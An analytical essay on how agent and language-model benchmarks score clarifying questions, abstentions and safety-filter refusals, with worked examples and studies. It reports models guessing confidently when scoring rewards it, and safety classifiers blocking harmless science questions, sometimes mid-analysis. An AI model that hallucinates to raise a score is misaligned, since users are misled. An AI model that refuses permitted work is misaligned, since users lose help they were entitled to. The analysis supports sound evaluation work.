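For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 computer tasks and wrote six incomplete versions of each, with the goal, background information or restrictions vague or missing. Five models attempted every version in four harnesses, and nobody answered their questions. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate fell by 57 percentage points on average, partly because some agents paused to ask for information they needed. Huang and colleagues note that pausing can be appropriate, but the run still counts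 as incomplete.

Scoring clarifying questions as failures doesn't lower the score of a model that never asks them. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 of them labeled ambiguous. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized more than half of the ambiguous ones, and often 60–80%. But the models almost always answered when given only the question. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, sought clarification on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

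The title overstates how much the models know. Many of them also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that calls every question ambiguous will catch all the ambiguous ones. The models are also old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest. Newer agents ask more often when they have a tool for it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models such a tool for 100 sessions of office work each. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In AM-Bench, the rate of questions varied more between harnesses than between models.

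### Six responses and their scores

An invented example shows how each response affects a comparison. A benchmark has 100 tasks, 20 of which omit something the model needs. Model A asks about all 20 and also asks needlessly on 8 of the 80 complete tasks. Model B never asks. With full information, A solves 75% of tasks and B solves 70%. Each solves 30% of the underspecified tasks when it has to guess the missing detail.

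| Response | Model A | Model B | New runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep the zero** | 72 × 0.75 = 54 | 80 × 0.70 + 20 × 0.30 = 62 | None |
| **Forbid questions** | 80 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.30 = 66 | 56 + 6 = 62 | Every model, all tasks |
| **Answer questions** | 80 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.75 = 75 | 56 + 6 = 62 | Every model, all tasks |
| **Complete the descriptions** | 100 × 0.75 = 75 | 100 × 0.70 = 70 | Every model, at least the 20 tasks |
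| **Give one point per good question** | 54 + 20 = 74 | 62 | None, if the transcripts exist |
| **Drop the 20 tasks** | 54 of 80 = 67.5% | 56 of 80 = 70% | None |

Continuing to score clarifying questions as zero measures how much work a model finishes when any question ends the job. Under this rule, B leads by 8 points although A is better at the tasks themselves. A loses 6 points on fully specified tasks where it asked needless questions, and B gains 6 from lucky guesses. This ranking would be right for a customer who starts a job in the evening and can't answer questions until morning. Keeping the rule also keeps new scores comparable with old ones.

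If the evaluator forbids questions and A obeys, A gains 12 points and takes the lead. Half of the gain comes from the eight complete tasks, most of which A could already solve, and the rest comes from guessing. The score now measures solving and guessing together, and the change favours models that used to ask. Even B needs to be rerun, because the new instruction might also change how it handles uncertainty.

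A simulated user is a program, usually another language model, that has the missing information and replies when the agent asks. With one, the score measures whether a model asks for what it needs and can use the answer. A leads B by 13 points, 4 from the complete tasks and 9 from the incomplete ones. B also gets a new run, because a model that never asked before might do so once it has a tool for asking.

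This calculation doesn't penalize A for its 28 questions, although 8 of them wasted somebody's time. The evaluator could subtract points for each question, but A would keep its lead until the penalty reached 13 ÷ 28, or about 0.46 points. A is therefore the better choice unless one interruption is about as bad as losing half a solved task.

Completing the descriptions removes the need to ask. The benchmark then measures how well a model carries out a clear specification, and A's lead shrinks to 5 points, which is how much better it is at that. Models that never ask gain the most. A's score of 75 also assumes that its needless questions no longer end the run. If they still did, A would get (72 + 20) × 0.75 = 69 and finish just behind B, so completing the descriptions doesn't fully remove the effect of the old rule.

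This repair has another drawback. A competent programmer recognizes some requirements without being told, for example that a tool for managing one project's files shouldn't overwrite files elsewhere. If the instructions list every such requirement, the benchmark no longer tests whether a model would think of them.

Giving credit for good questions rewards a model for identifying the gap, even if it never finishes the task. The size of the credit largely determines the result. A leads 74 to 62 if a good question earns a full point, but the models tie at 62 if it earns 0.4 points. An evaluator who sets the value after seeing the scores can pick the winner. The evaluator can apply the credit to stored transcripts, but the models produced those transcripts without being told that questions could earn credit. If the new instructions mention the credit, the evaluator has to rerun every model.

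Dropping the tasks limits the benchmark to tasks with complete specifications. B's score rises from 62% to 70%, but B leads only because A still loses points for needless questions. If those questions no longer ended the run, A would solve 60 of the 80 tasks, or 75%.

### What happens when a simulated user answers

Huang and colleagues estimate how real runs would score if their questions were answered, without simulating a user. They replace the result of each run that asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. Let *C* be 1 if the run asked a question and 0 otherwise, let *J* be 1 if it succeeded and 0 otherwise, and let *F* be the average result on the complete version. The run's score is then (1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*. For model A, this gives a total of 72 × 0.75 + 28 × 0.75 = 75, the same as in the table.

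The formula assumes that an answer supplies all the missing information and that the agent then works as well as if it had started with that information. Studies in which agents get answers to their questions suggest this is too optimistic.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o shortened each report, and the study compared three settings. In the Full setting, the agent received the original report. In the Hidden setting, it received the short version and could not ask questions. In the Interaction setting, it received the short version and had to question a simulated user. GPT-4o also played the user and was told to use only the information it had been given.

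Asking questions raised every model's success rate, by up to 74% over its rate in the Hidden setting, but no model matched its rate with the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of that rate, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 61%, and the open model Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Sonnet 4's figure is lower than Sonnet 3.5's because Sonnet 4 did much better with the full report. After asking, the two models solved similar shares of the tasks, 41.8% and 39.6%.

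In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either a full or a short report and let it choose whether to ask questions. They also varied the instructions. The neutral version said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said that asking was critical to success. In the table, a needless question is one asked about a full report, and a missed question is a failure to ask about a short one.

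| Model | Needless, neutral prompt | Missed, neutral prompt | Needless, strong prompt | Missed, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| **Claude Sonnet 3.5** | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| **Qwen 3 Coder** | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The strong prompt made Sonnet 4 better at judging when to ask, but it made Llama ask about almost everything and didn't change Qwen's behavior. Encouraging questions therefore changes the comparison between models, just as forbidding them does.

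In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI tested stronger models on longer tasks. They removed details from tasks in three existing agent benchmarks, producing 285 incomplete versions, and ran agents on each version to find out whether the missing detail mattered. They classed a version as outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded but the outcomes varied, and benign if agents reliably inferred the detail. This step matters for any repair that treats questions as useful, because a prompt can look incomplete to a reader even when the agent could find the missing detail in a file.

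The agents could question a simulated user that had access to the original task and answered only questions about the details Pu and colleagues had removed. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Incomplete tasks | Model | Runs with a question | Solved without a user | Solved with a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Pro** | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
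| **SWE-bench Pro** | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| **MCP-Atlas** | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| **MCP-Atlas** | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |

On SWE-bench Pro, the ranking reverses as it does in the invented example. Sonnet leads GPT-5.2 by 10 points when nobody can answer the models' questions and trails it by 12 when somebody can. Each figure comes from 100 task versions, so chance could explain a gap of a few points but probably not a swing of 22. Pu and colleagues used only SWE-bench Pro tasks that three reference models had each solved with full instructions, which probably excluded many of the broken tasks that OpenAI's audit later found.

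On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet both gained 32 points when they could question the user, but GPT-5.2 needed many more questions. It gained 0.07 points per question, against 0.17 for Sonnet. If a benchmark reported only the success rate, the two would look almost equal, although GPT-5.2 interrupts its user far more. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions.

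Pu and colleagues also told Sonnet 4.5 how valuable the user's time was. When the prompt described a supervisor who was waiting to answer, the model asked 266 questions over 300 runs. When the prompt described a busy executive whom the model should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124. Its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points with the supervisor and by 16.7 with the executive. The six responses leave out the compromise in the executive prompt, which discourages trivial questions without forcing the model to guess about something essential.

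A simulated user introduces its own sources of error. The one in Ambig-SWE also knew which files the agent had to change, information that the Full setting did not supply. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the tasks in which it obtained these locations and 38% of the others. The two groups may have differed in difficulty, so the locations may not explain the whole gap. Still, an agent could benefit from this extra information as well as from recovering the missing details. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also warn that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one.

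The timing of an answer also affects its value. In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues turned off the agents' tool for asking questions and inserted the missing information into the conversation at fixed points. Without the information, agents solved 40% of the MCP-Atlas tasks with an unclear goal in at least one of three attempts. The rate was 78% when the information came a tenth of the way through the run, 44% when it came halfway, and 80% when agents had the full instructions from the start. Information about which data to use remained somewhat useful until about halfway through.

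When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 could choose when to ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the task, respectively. A model can therefore score low even when a simulated user always replies, because it asked too late. That score is fair if the benchmark is meant to measure working with people, but if it is meant to measure writing code, the evaluator should complete the task description rather than rely on a simulated user.

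Gulati and colleagues and Pu and colleagues both tested agents on incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany, the office-work benchmark, and gave them a tool for asking questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions in one study and 87% of runs in the other, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% and 79%. The studies used different selections of tasks, and other parts of the set-up may have differed too. A figure such as "model A asks on all 20" therefore describes a model in one particular test, and a developer can't use it to estimate how much the zeros lower scores on another benchmark.

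### Scoring the questions themselves

An evaluator who gives credit for questions has to prevent a model from earning it by asking about everything. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues designed a score to prevent this in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, also from Scale AI. They took 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks and inserted 1,131 blockers, which are gaps or contradictions that the agent can't resolve alone. One database task is to find the number of "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". A list records each blocker with its resolution.

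When the agent asks a question, a language model compares it with the list. It returns the resolution if the question targets a blocker, and "irrelevant question" otherwise. Elfeki and colleagues kept only tasks that reference models solved at most 5% of the time without help, so guessing rarely works. They also required at least one model to solve close to 90% when it had all the resolutions.

The score, Ask-F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker. Recall is the share of blockers that those questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

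Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers and the agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Recall is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, and precision is 4 ÷ 50, or 8%. Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.80 × 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an agent can't make up for very low precision with high recall. An agent that asks five questions and resolves three blockers scores 60% on recall, precision and Ask-F1.

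In the invented example, with one gap per task and one question each time, model A has a recall of 100% and a precision of 20 ÷ 28, or 71%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 83%. Model B resolves no gaps, so its Ask-F1 is zero. These scores show a difference in asking that isn't visible in the totals of 54 and 62, but they don't show which model solves more tasks.

The published formula counts a question as relevant if it targets any blocker, even one the agent has already resolved, so an agent can raise its score by repeating itself. If the agent with 50 questions asked 50 more about a resolved blocker, precision would rise to 54 ÷ 100 and Ask-F1 to about 64%, although the user would have learned to ignore the agent. Elfeki and colleagues deduct points for such duplicates when they reward questions during training. Evaluators who rank agents by Ask-F1 should do the same.

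All the models tested did far worse when they had to ask for the missing information than when they had it from the start. A task counted as solved if one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks | Model | Solved with full information | Solved with the option to ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database** | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% |
| **Database** | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% |
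| **Database** | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% |
| **Software** | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |
| **Software** | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| **Software** | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |

The drop is steep because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass a task. An agent that finds three of four still fails. The figures therefore don't mean that these models would fail nine out of ten ordinary software tasks that omit a detail.

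Opus 4.6 solved the most software tasks when models could ask questions, but it had the lowest Ask-F1 because only 26% of its questions targeted a blocker. The two metrics are therefore not interchangeable. A developer whose model asks a few good questions would prefer Ask-F1, while one whose model asks until it has what it needs would prefer the success rate, so an evaluator should choose the metric before seeing the results.

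Giving credit for questions is a sound repair only if models have to become more useful to earn it. Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions and tested it on tasks it had not seen. On the database tasks, its Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% and its success rate from 11% to 24%. The training reward did not count solved tasks, so the higher success rate is some evidence that Ask-F1 measures a useful skill. But the test had only 30 tasks in each field and used the same kind of blockers as the training.

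Their decision to hide most blockers until the agent starts working also affects what counts as a good question. Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could only read the task. A one-turn test of clarification would miss most of this ability. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) similarly found, using 2,250 ambiguous versions of short coding problems, that agents' scores for their first reply correlated only weakly with their scores over a whole conversation (0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

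ClarEval uses fixed scripts instead of a language model to play the user, so the replies are identical from one run to the next. It measures how many turns an agent takes to obtain each missing requirement. GPT-5-Coder averaged 1.5 turns and Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 2.4. This average covers only the requirements that the agent obtained, so an agent that gives up on the difficult ones can look efficient. Li and colleagues therefore also report the share of requirements obtained, which was 95% for GPT-5-Coder.

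A benchmark that rewards clarifying questions also needs fully specified tasks, where asking is a mistake. *CLEAT* (2026) reports how often agents ask about vague instructions separately from how accurately they judge whether a question is needed. Methods that asked equally often could differ substantially in accuracy. Without the fully specified tasks, model A's eight needless questions would have gone unnoticed.

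### Instructions that forbid questions

OpenAI has published prompts that do what the Hacker News commenter described. Its *CUA eval extra information* (2025) describes tests of its computer-using agent, a model that operates a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. For WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of websites, the prompts included the sentence "DO NOT ask the user any question if you encounter an issue!" They also gave the agent full authority until it had completed the task, and specified which answer to submit if it believed the task was impossible.

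For OSWorld, which covers ordinary desktop computer tasks, OpenAI told the agent in the prompt, "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." OpenAI added no instructions for the website benchmark WebVoyager. The notes therefore show that OpenAI chose separately for each benchmark whether to forbid questions.

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* reports that the agent scored 38.1% on OSWorld. It also says the agent asks users to confirm sensitive actions, such as entering login details. The OSWorld prompt, however, supplied passwords and told the agent it did not need confirmation. The 38.1% therefore came from a more autonomous configuration than the one OpenAI described to customers.

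On WebArena, the agent was only one point ahead of the best earlier web agent, which scored 57.1%. The prompts also contained tips for each website and rules for formatting answers, and OpenAI modelled them on an earlier published method. The notes include no score without these additions, so nobody can tell how much the ban on questions contributed, or whether the agent would have led without it. OpenAI published the wording, so other developers can use it or object to it.

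### Whether "do not ask" is gaming

There is a good case for the instruction in unattended use, because it correctly tells the model that nobody will reply. A business that runs agents overnight would probably write the same sentence. Under the old rule, model A scores 54 because it waits for a reply that never comes. With the instruction it scores 66, which is also what the business would get with the same prompt. NIST's advice to state the rules that the evaluator intends to enforce also supports including the instruction.

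That defence fails if the product runs without the sentence. Customers would get a model that stops on 28 of 100 tasks, and the developer would have raised the reported score from 54 to 66 without improving the product. This is gaming even if every competitor receives the same prompt. The developer can avoid the problem by including the sentence by default in unattended jobs, or by reporting 54.

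Even when the product matches the benchmark, the higher score can hide a loss. Of the 28 runs that used to end in a question, 12 now end in a correct result and 16 in a wrong one. The benchmark gives a question and a wrong result the same zero, but a wrong result can be much worse for a customer. An unnecessary question about a photo's brightness takes little time to answer, whereas a wrong guess about which customer records to delete may be impossible to undo. If errors of this kind matter, an unattended agent should stop and leave its question for the morning, and a prompt that forbids this makes the benchmark less like the job.

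Unstated restrictions are a particular danger. In AM-Bench, missing or vague restrictions barely affected whether agents finished, but they lowered the share of runs that respected the restrictions by 73 percentage points. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would not prevent most of these violations, so allowing questions is not enough to make an agent safe to leave alone. But a sentence that grants full authority could make matters worse by discouraging the few questions that might have helped.

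For interactive use, where a person can reply, the ban on clarifying questions counts as a crude correction in this case, despite the usual objection that it removes a behaviour users want. Model A's true success rate with a cooperative user is 75%. The ban raises its score from 54 to 66, which is closer to 75, and puts A ahead of B, as a simulated user would.

Forbidding questions doesn't work for every model. Suppose model C asks about the same 20 tasks, never asks needlessly, and solves 68% with full information. With its questions answered, it scores 68 and beats B's 62. With questions forbidden, it scores 80 × 0.68 + 20 × 0.30 = 60.4 and loses to B. The instruction removes C's advantage, which is asking only when necessary, so developers would have little reason to train for it. Elfeki and colleagues similarly complain that benchmarks in general give a model that happens to guess a missing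 requirement the same score as one that would have asked.

The ban can also make a bad product look good. Model D is like A but asks needless questions on 40 of the 80 complete tasks, so it interrupts its user on 60 of the 100 tasks. With questions forbidden, it scores 66, the same as A. A developer who knows this and advertises the 66 as evidence that the assistant is helpful is gaming the benchmark, because the prompt hides a fault that every user will encounter.

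A and D differ in the questions that the instruction suppresses, which the developer already has in its transcripts. About 71% of A's questions concern a real gap, compared with 33% of D's. Real models are likely to fall between clear cases. In LHAW, for example, a language model reviewed the GPT-5.2 runs that included questions and flagged unnecessary clarification in 38% of them. A simulated user is the better fix for an interactive benchmark if most of the suppressed questions were needed, but the zero scores were largely fair if most were unnecessary.

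A model can also cope with missing details by guessing. Epoch AI's *OSWorld* points out that some of that benchmark's instructions are ambiguous, so a higher score could reflect better computer use or better guessing of what the task's author meant. Banning questions makes these harder to tell apart, because every model must then guess, and a model that has seen similar tasks in training will probably guess better. The evaluator can separate the two by running the same models on the ambiguous tasks with the missing details filled in. In the invented example, A's success rate on the 20 incomplete tasks would rise from 30% to 75%. A model that scores nearly as well without those details would deserve a closer look, since it may have learned the author's habits rather than how to infer what a user wants.

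## Admitted ignorance, refusals and policy loopholes

A model can ask the user for a missing detail, but it often has nobody to ask when it doesn't know a fact. It can then guess or admit that it doesn't know, and most benchmarks score the admission zero, the same as a wrong answer. People also dispute the zeros given when a safety filter blocks a harmless test question, or when a model acting as a customer service agent helps a customer get around the company's policy.

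### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues attribute them partly to training, because some facts appear too rarely in the training text for a model to learn, and partly to how benchmarks score answers.

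Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know." A model with a probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by answering, so guessing raises its average score whenever *p* is above zero. If a model picks random dates for 365 people's birthdays, it can expect to get about one right and state about 364 falsehoods, yet it would rank above a model that admits it doesn't know any of them.

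Developers use benchmark scores to choose between training methods and model versions, so this incentive affects the models people use. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA and SWE-bench, gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses on a scale, and even there an admission may score lower than a response containing a hallucination. Some benchmarks test specifically for hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests can't outweigh all the others that reward guessing, so they want the established benchmarks to change their scoring.

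An admission of ignorance is not a correct answer, so counting it as a full pass would create a false pass. The complaint about the old rule is that it scores an admission no better than a wrong answer, even though a wrong answer can mislead someone. The old rule is reasonable for measuring how many facts a model can produce when it has to answer, but poor for measuring whether people can rely on what the model tells them.

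### Scoring with a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose that evaluators state a confidence threshold *t* in the prompt and tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points.

With this penalty, answering pays only above the threshold. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

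*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

Multiplying this by 1 − *t*, which is positive, keeps its sign the same and gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. So answering has a higher expected score than the zero for "I don't know" exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer, because answering scores an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70% it should abstain, because answering scores an average of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points. The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which must be a slip. With that penalty, the model at 70% would gain an average of 0.1 points by answering, although it is instructed to abstain.

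Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the correct penalty of 3. They also describe an equivalent rule that gives *t* points for abstaining and 0 for an error. With *t* = 0.75, answering scores better on average only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

The two rules reward the same choices but give very different scores. Suppose a cautious model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30. With penalties it scores 60 − 10 × 3 = 30. With credit for abstaining it scores 60 + 30 × 0.75 = 82.5. On the scale that *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses, where a correct answer earns 1 − *t* and an error loses *t*, it scores 60 × 0.25 − 10 × 0.75 = 7.5. A developer could pick the scale with the most flattering number. A reader can guard against this by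 checking what a model would score if it always abstained, which is 0, 75 and 0 on the three scales.

The threshold can also determine which model scores higher. The table compares the cautious model with a bold one that answers every question and gets 68 right.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 60 | 68 |
| **0.5** | 1 | 50 | 36 |
| **0.75** | 3 | 30 | −28 |
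| **0.9** | 9 | −30 | −220 |

The cautious model scores higher than the other when the threshold is above about 0.27. An evaluator who sets the threshold after seeing the responses can therefore choose which model wins, just as an evaluator can by setting the credit for clarifying questions. At a threshold of 0.9, both models would have scored higher by never answering.

The table assumes that the models respond the same way at every threshold, but benchmarks state the threshold so that models can adapt to it. At a threshold of 0, the cautious model should guess on the 30 questions it skipped, and if it got nine of them right, it would score 69 and beat the bold model. Kalai and colleagues report a real case of this kind on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than its GPT-5-mini. o4-mini answered nearly everything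 and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained. When the prompt explained the scoring, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

Stating a threshold therefore changes the task. Applying the penalty to stored responses would take less compute than new runs, but it would penalize models for guesses they made under a rule that rewarded guessing.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether the new rule would change a developer's incentives. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The method has the model answer twice, asks the same model whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Without a stated rule, it reduced both errors and correct answers, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected it. With the rule in the prompt, the method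 raised every model's score at all four thresholds in the table. (At a threshold of 0, where abstaining makes no sense, it picked the better of the two answers.)

Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they first made the proposal, and a rule that rewards abstaining would favour GPT-5-mini over models that guess more. This is a reason to have someone else choose the threshold, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

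### Objections to the threshold

A model can follow the rule only if it can estimate how likely it is to be right. The penalty gives it a reason to abstain but doesn't provide that estimate. Without the hallucination-reducing method, all four models in the experiment scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. They would have done better by always abstaining, which ordinary accuracy scores don't show.

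More seriously, models may respond to the rule's wording but not to the number in it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold, the opposite of what the rule requires.

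At the same threshold, two equally fair paraphrases of the rule also produced different abstention rates, 35% and 10%. An evaluator could therefore change the scores considerably by rewording the prompt while keeping the same threshold and penalty.

Moon suggests a check that doesn't require knowing how confident a model is. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 0.5, it shouldn't answer the same question at 0.9. One of the 12 versions was inconsistent in this way on about 40% of the questions. These results may not apply to the strongest models, since the four in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more as the threshold rose. But a high abstention rate alone doesn't show that a model is weighing its chances.

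A single penalty also treats all errors alike, though Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator. They accept that any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but defend stating one because every model is then scored under the same known rule.

It is less clear that the rule belongs in coding benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues want to add thresholds to SWE-bench, while Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that models should never make up facts but can usefully try code that might not work. The difference is how easily the user can detect an error. A programmer can run a patch and throw it away if it fails, but someone who reads a false birthday can't test it that way. This favours a low threshold for patches that fail visibly and a high one for those that could introduce a hidden security fault.

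Artificial Analysis already penalizes wrong answers in AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as correct ones. The penalty of one point per error corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. At launch, all but three models gave more wrong answers than correct ones.

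Artificial Analysis still reports this net score, with no penalty for declining to answer. But very different models can get the same net score. A score of 20 could mean 20% correct and 80% declined, or 60% correct and 40% wrong. If the evaluator also publishes the percentages correct, wrong and declined, readers can apply whatever penalty suits their own use.

### Claude Fable 5 and the blocked questions

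In June 2026, evaluators had to decide how to score Claude Fable 5, which never received some of their questions. Anthropic released the model with classifiers that screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the engineering of AI models before they reached it. It announced that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer some queries instead.

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that blocked prompts were handled differently depending on how the evaluator reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered them automatically. A separate log recorded the switch, so an evaluator who read only the answers could miss it. Through the developer interface, the evaluator got a refusal and could either count it as a failure or enable a fallback that sent the prompt to Opus 4.8.

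Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, chose the fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that refusals were common, especially on biology and cybersecurity questions. The company also published scores that counted the refusals as failures, and it did the same for the next version in September, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

| Model and benchmark | Substitute answers counted | Blocked tasks counted as failures |
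|---|---|---|
| **Fable 5, GPQA Diamond** | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| **Fable 5, Vals Index** | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| **Fable 5.1, SRE Bench** | 22.90% | 10.69% |
| **Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1** | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| **Fable 5.1, Vals Index** | 67.87% | 66.85% |

On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, the change moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The 37.62-point difference came from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Opus 4.8 supplied about four in ten of the correct answers in the higher score. The lower score doesn't measure Fable 5's knowledge of science either. If Opus 4.8 got 93% of the blocked questions right, then the classifiers blocked about 40% of the test, and Fable 5 got about 93% of the rest right.

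The overall index hardly changed, presumably because few of its tasks involved the blocked topics. A biologist would have learned almost nothing from it about how often the service refuses biology questions.

The same SRE Bench runs can be given three defensible scores. The fallback was involved in 195 of the 262 tasks. The two published scores are 23%, which counts all 60 solved tasks, and 11%, which counts only the 28 that Fable 5.1 solved without the fallback. Those 28 are also 42% of the 67 tasks on which it had no help. But 42% may be too high an estimate for the whole benchmark, because only 32 of the 195 assisted tasks were solved and the blocked tasks may have been harder.

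Artificial Analysis counted the substitute answers and published a single blended score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, and that Fable 5 came first with 64.9. On those tasks, comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 meant comparing Opus 4.8 with itself. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the blended score was 53% with 9% of the questions refused, so counting the refusals as failures would have lowered the score by at most nine percentage points.

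Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long computer tasks, reports the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone separately from those in which Opus 4.8 took part. On the tasks Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. On the tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. Over all tasks, the combined system scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%.

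These figures support a more specific conclusion than a blended score does. When it could work alone, Fable 5 was clearly stronger than Opus 4.8 and close to GPT-5.5, and the safeguards put the combined system slightly further behind GPT-5.5. However, the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, which would give a combined score of about 21%. The published total doesn't match this, probably because it uses a different count.

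### Scoring the model or the product

If a benchmark is meant to measure Fable 5's own ability, a blocked question provides no evidence. Scoring it as zero would wrongly fail the model whenever it could have answered, and counting Opus 4.8's answer would give Fable 5 credit it didn't earn. The evaluator should compare models only on the questions that reached Fable 5 and publish how many were excluded.

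If the target is the product, both GPQA scores are accurate, but for different customers. Customers could expect about 93% on such questions with the fallback enabled and about 56% without it. LatchBio, which tested Fable 5.1 on biology tasks, found that the safeguards still blocked harmless work, sometimes mid-analysis, and recommended enabling a fallback. The higher score is the relevant one for customers who follow that advice, but it measures a service that uses several models.

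Each way of scoring also creates an incentive. Suppose a model can solve 45 of 50 easy questions and 15 of 50 hard ones, or 60% in total. If its filter blocks 40 of the hard questions, including 12 it could have solved, it scores 48 out of the remaining 60, or 80%. Dropping blocked questions rewards a developer whose filter happens to remove hard ones. Counting substitute answers lets a developer send a weak model's hardest questions to a stronger one. This may make a better product, but the score is then weak evidence of what the model named on the leaderboard can do.

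Counting refusals as failures prevents both, but it discourages all caution, including refusals that protect people. A benchmark that contained real requests for help with a weapon should reward refusing them. But blocking a GPQA question probably protects nobody, because the answer is already public. For a customer who needs science answers, a zero on a blocked question reflects a real product failure, even if the developer had good reasons for the filter.

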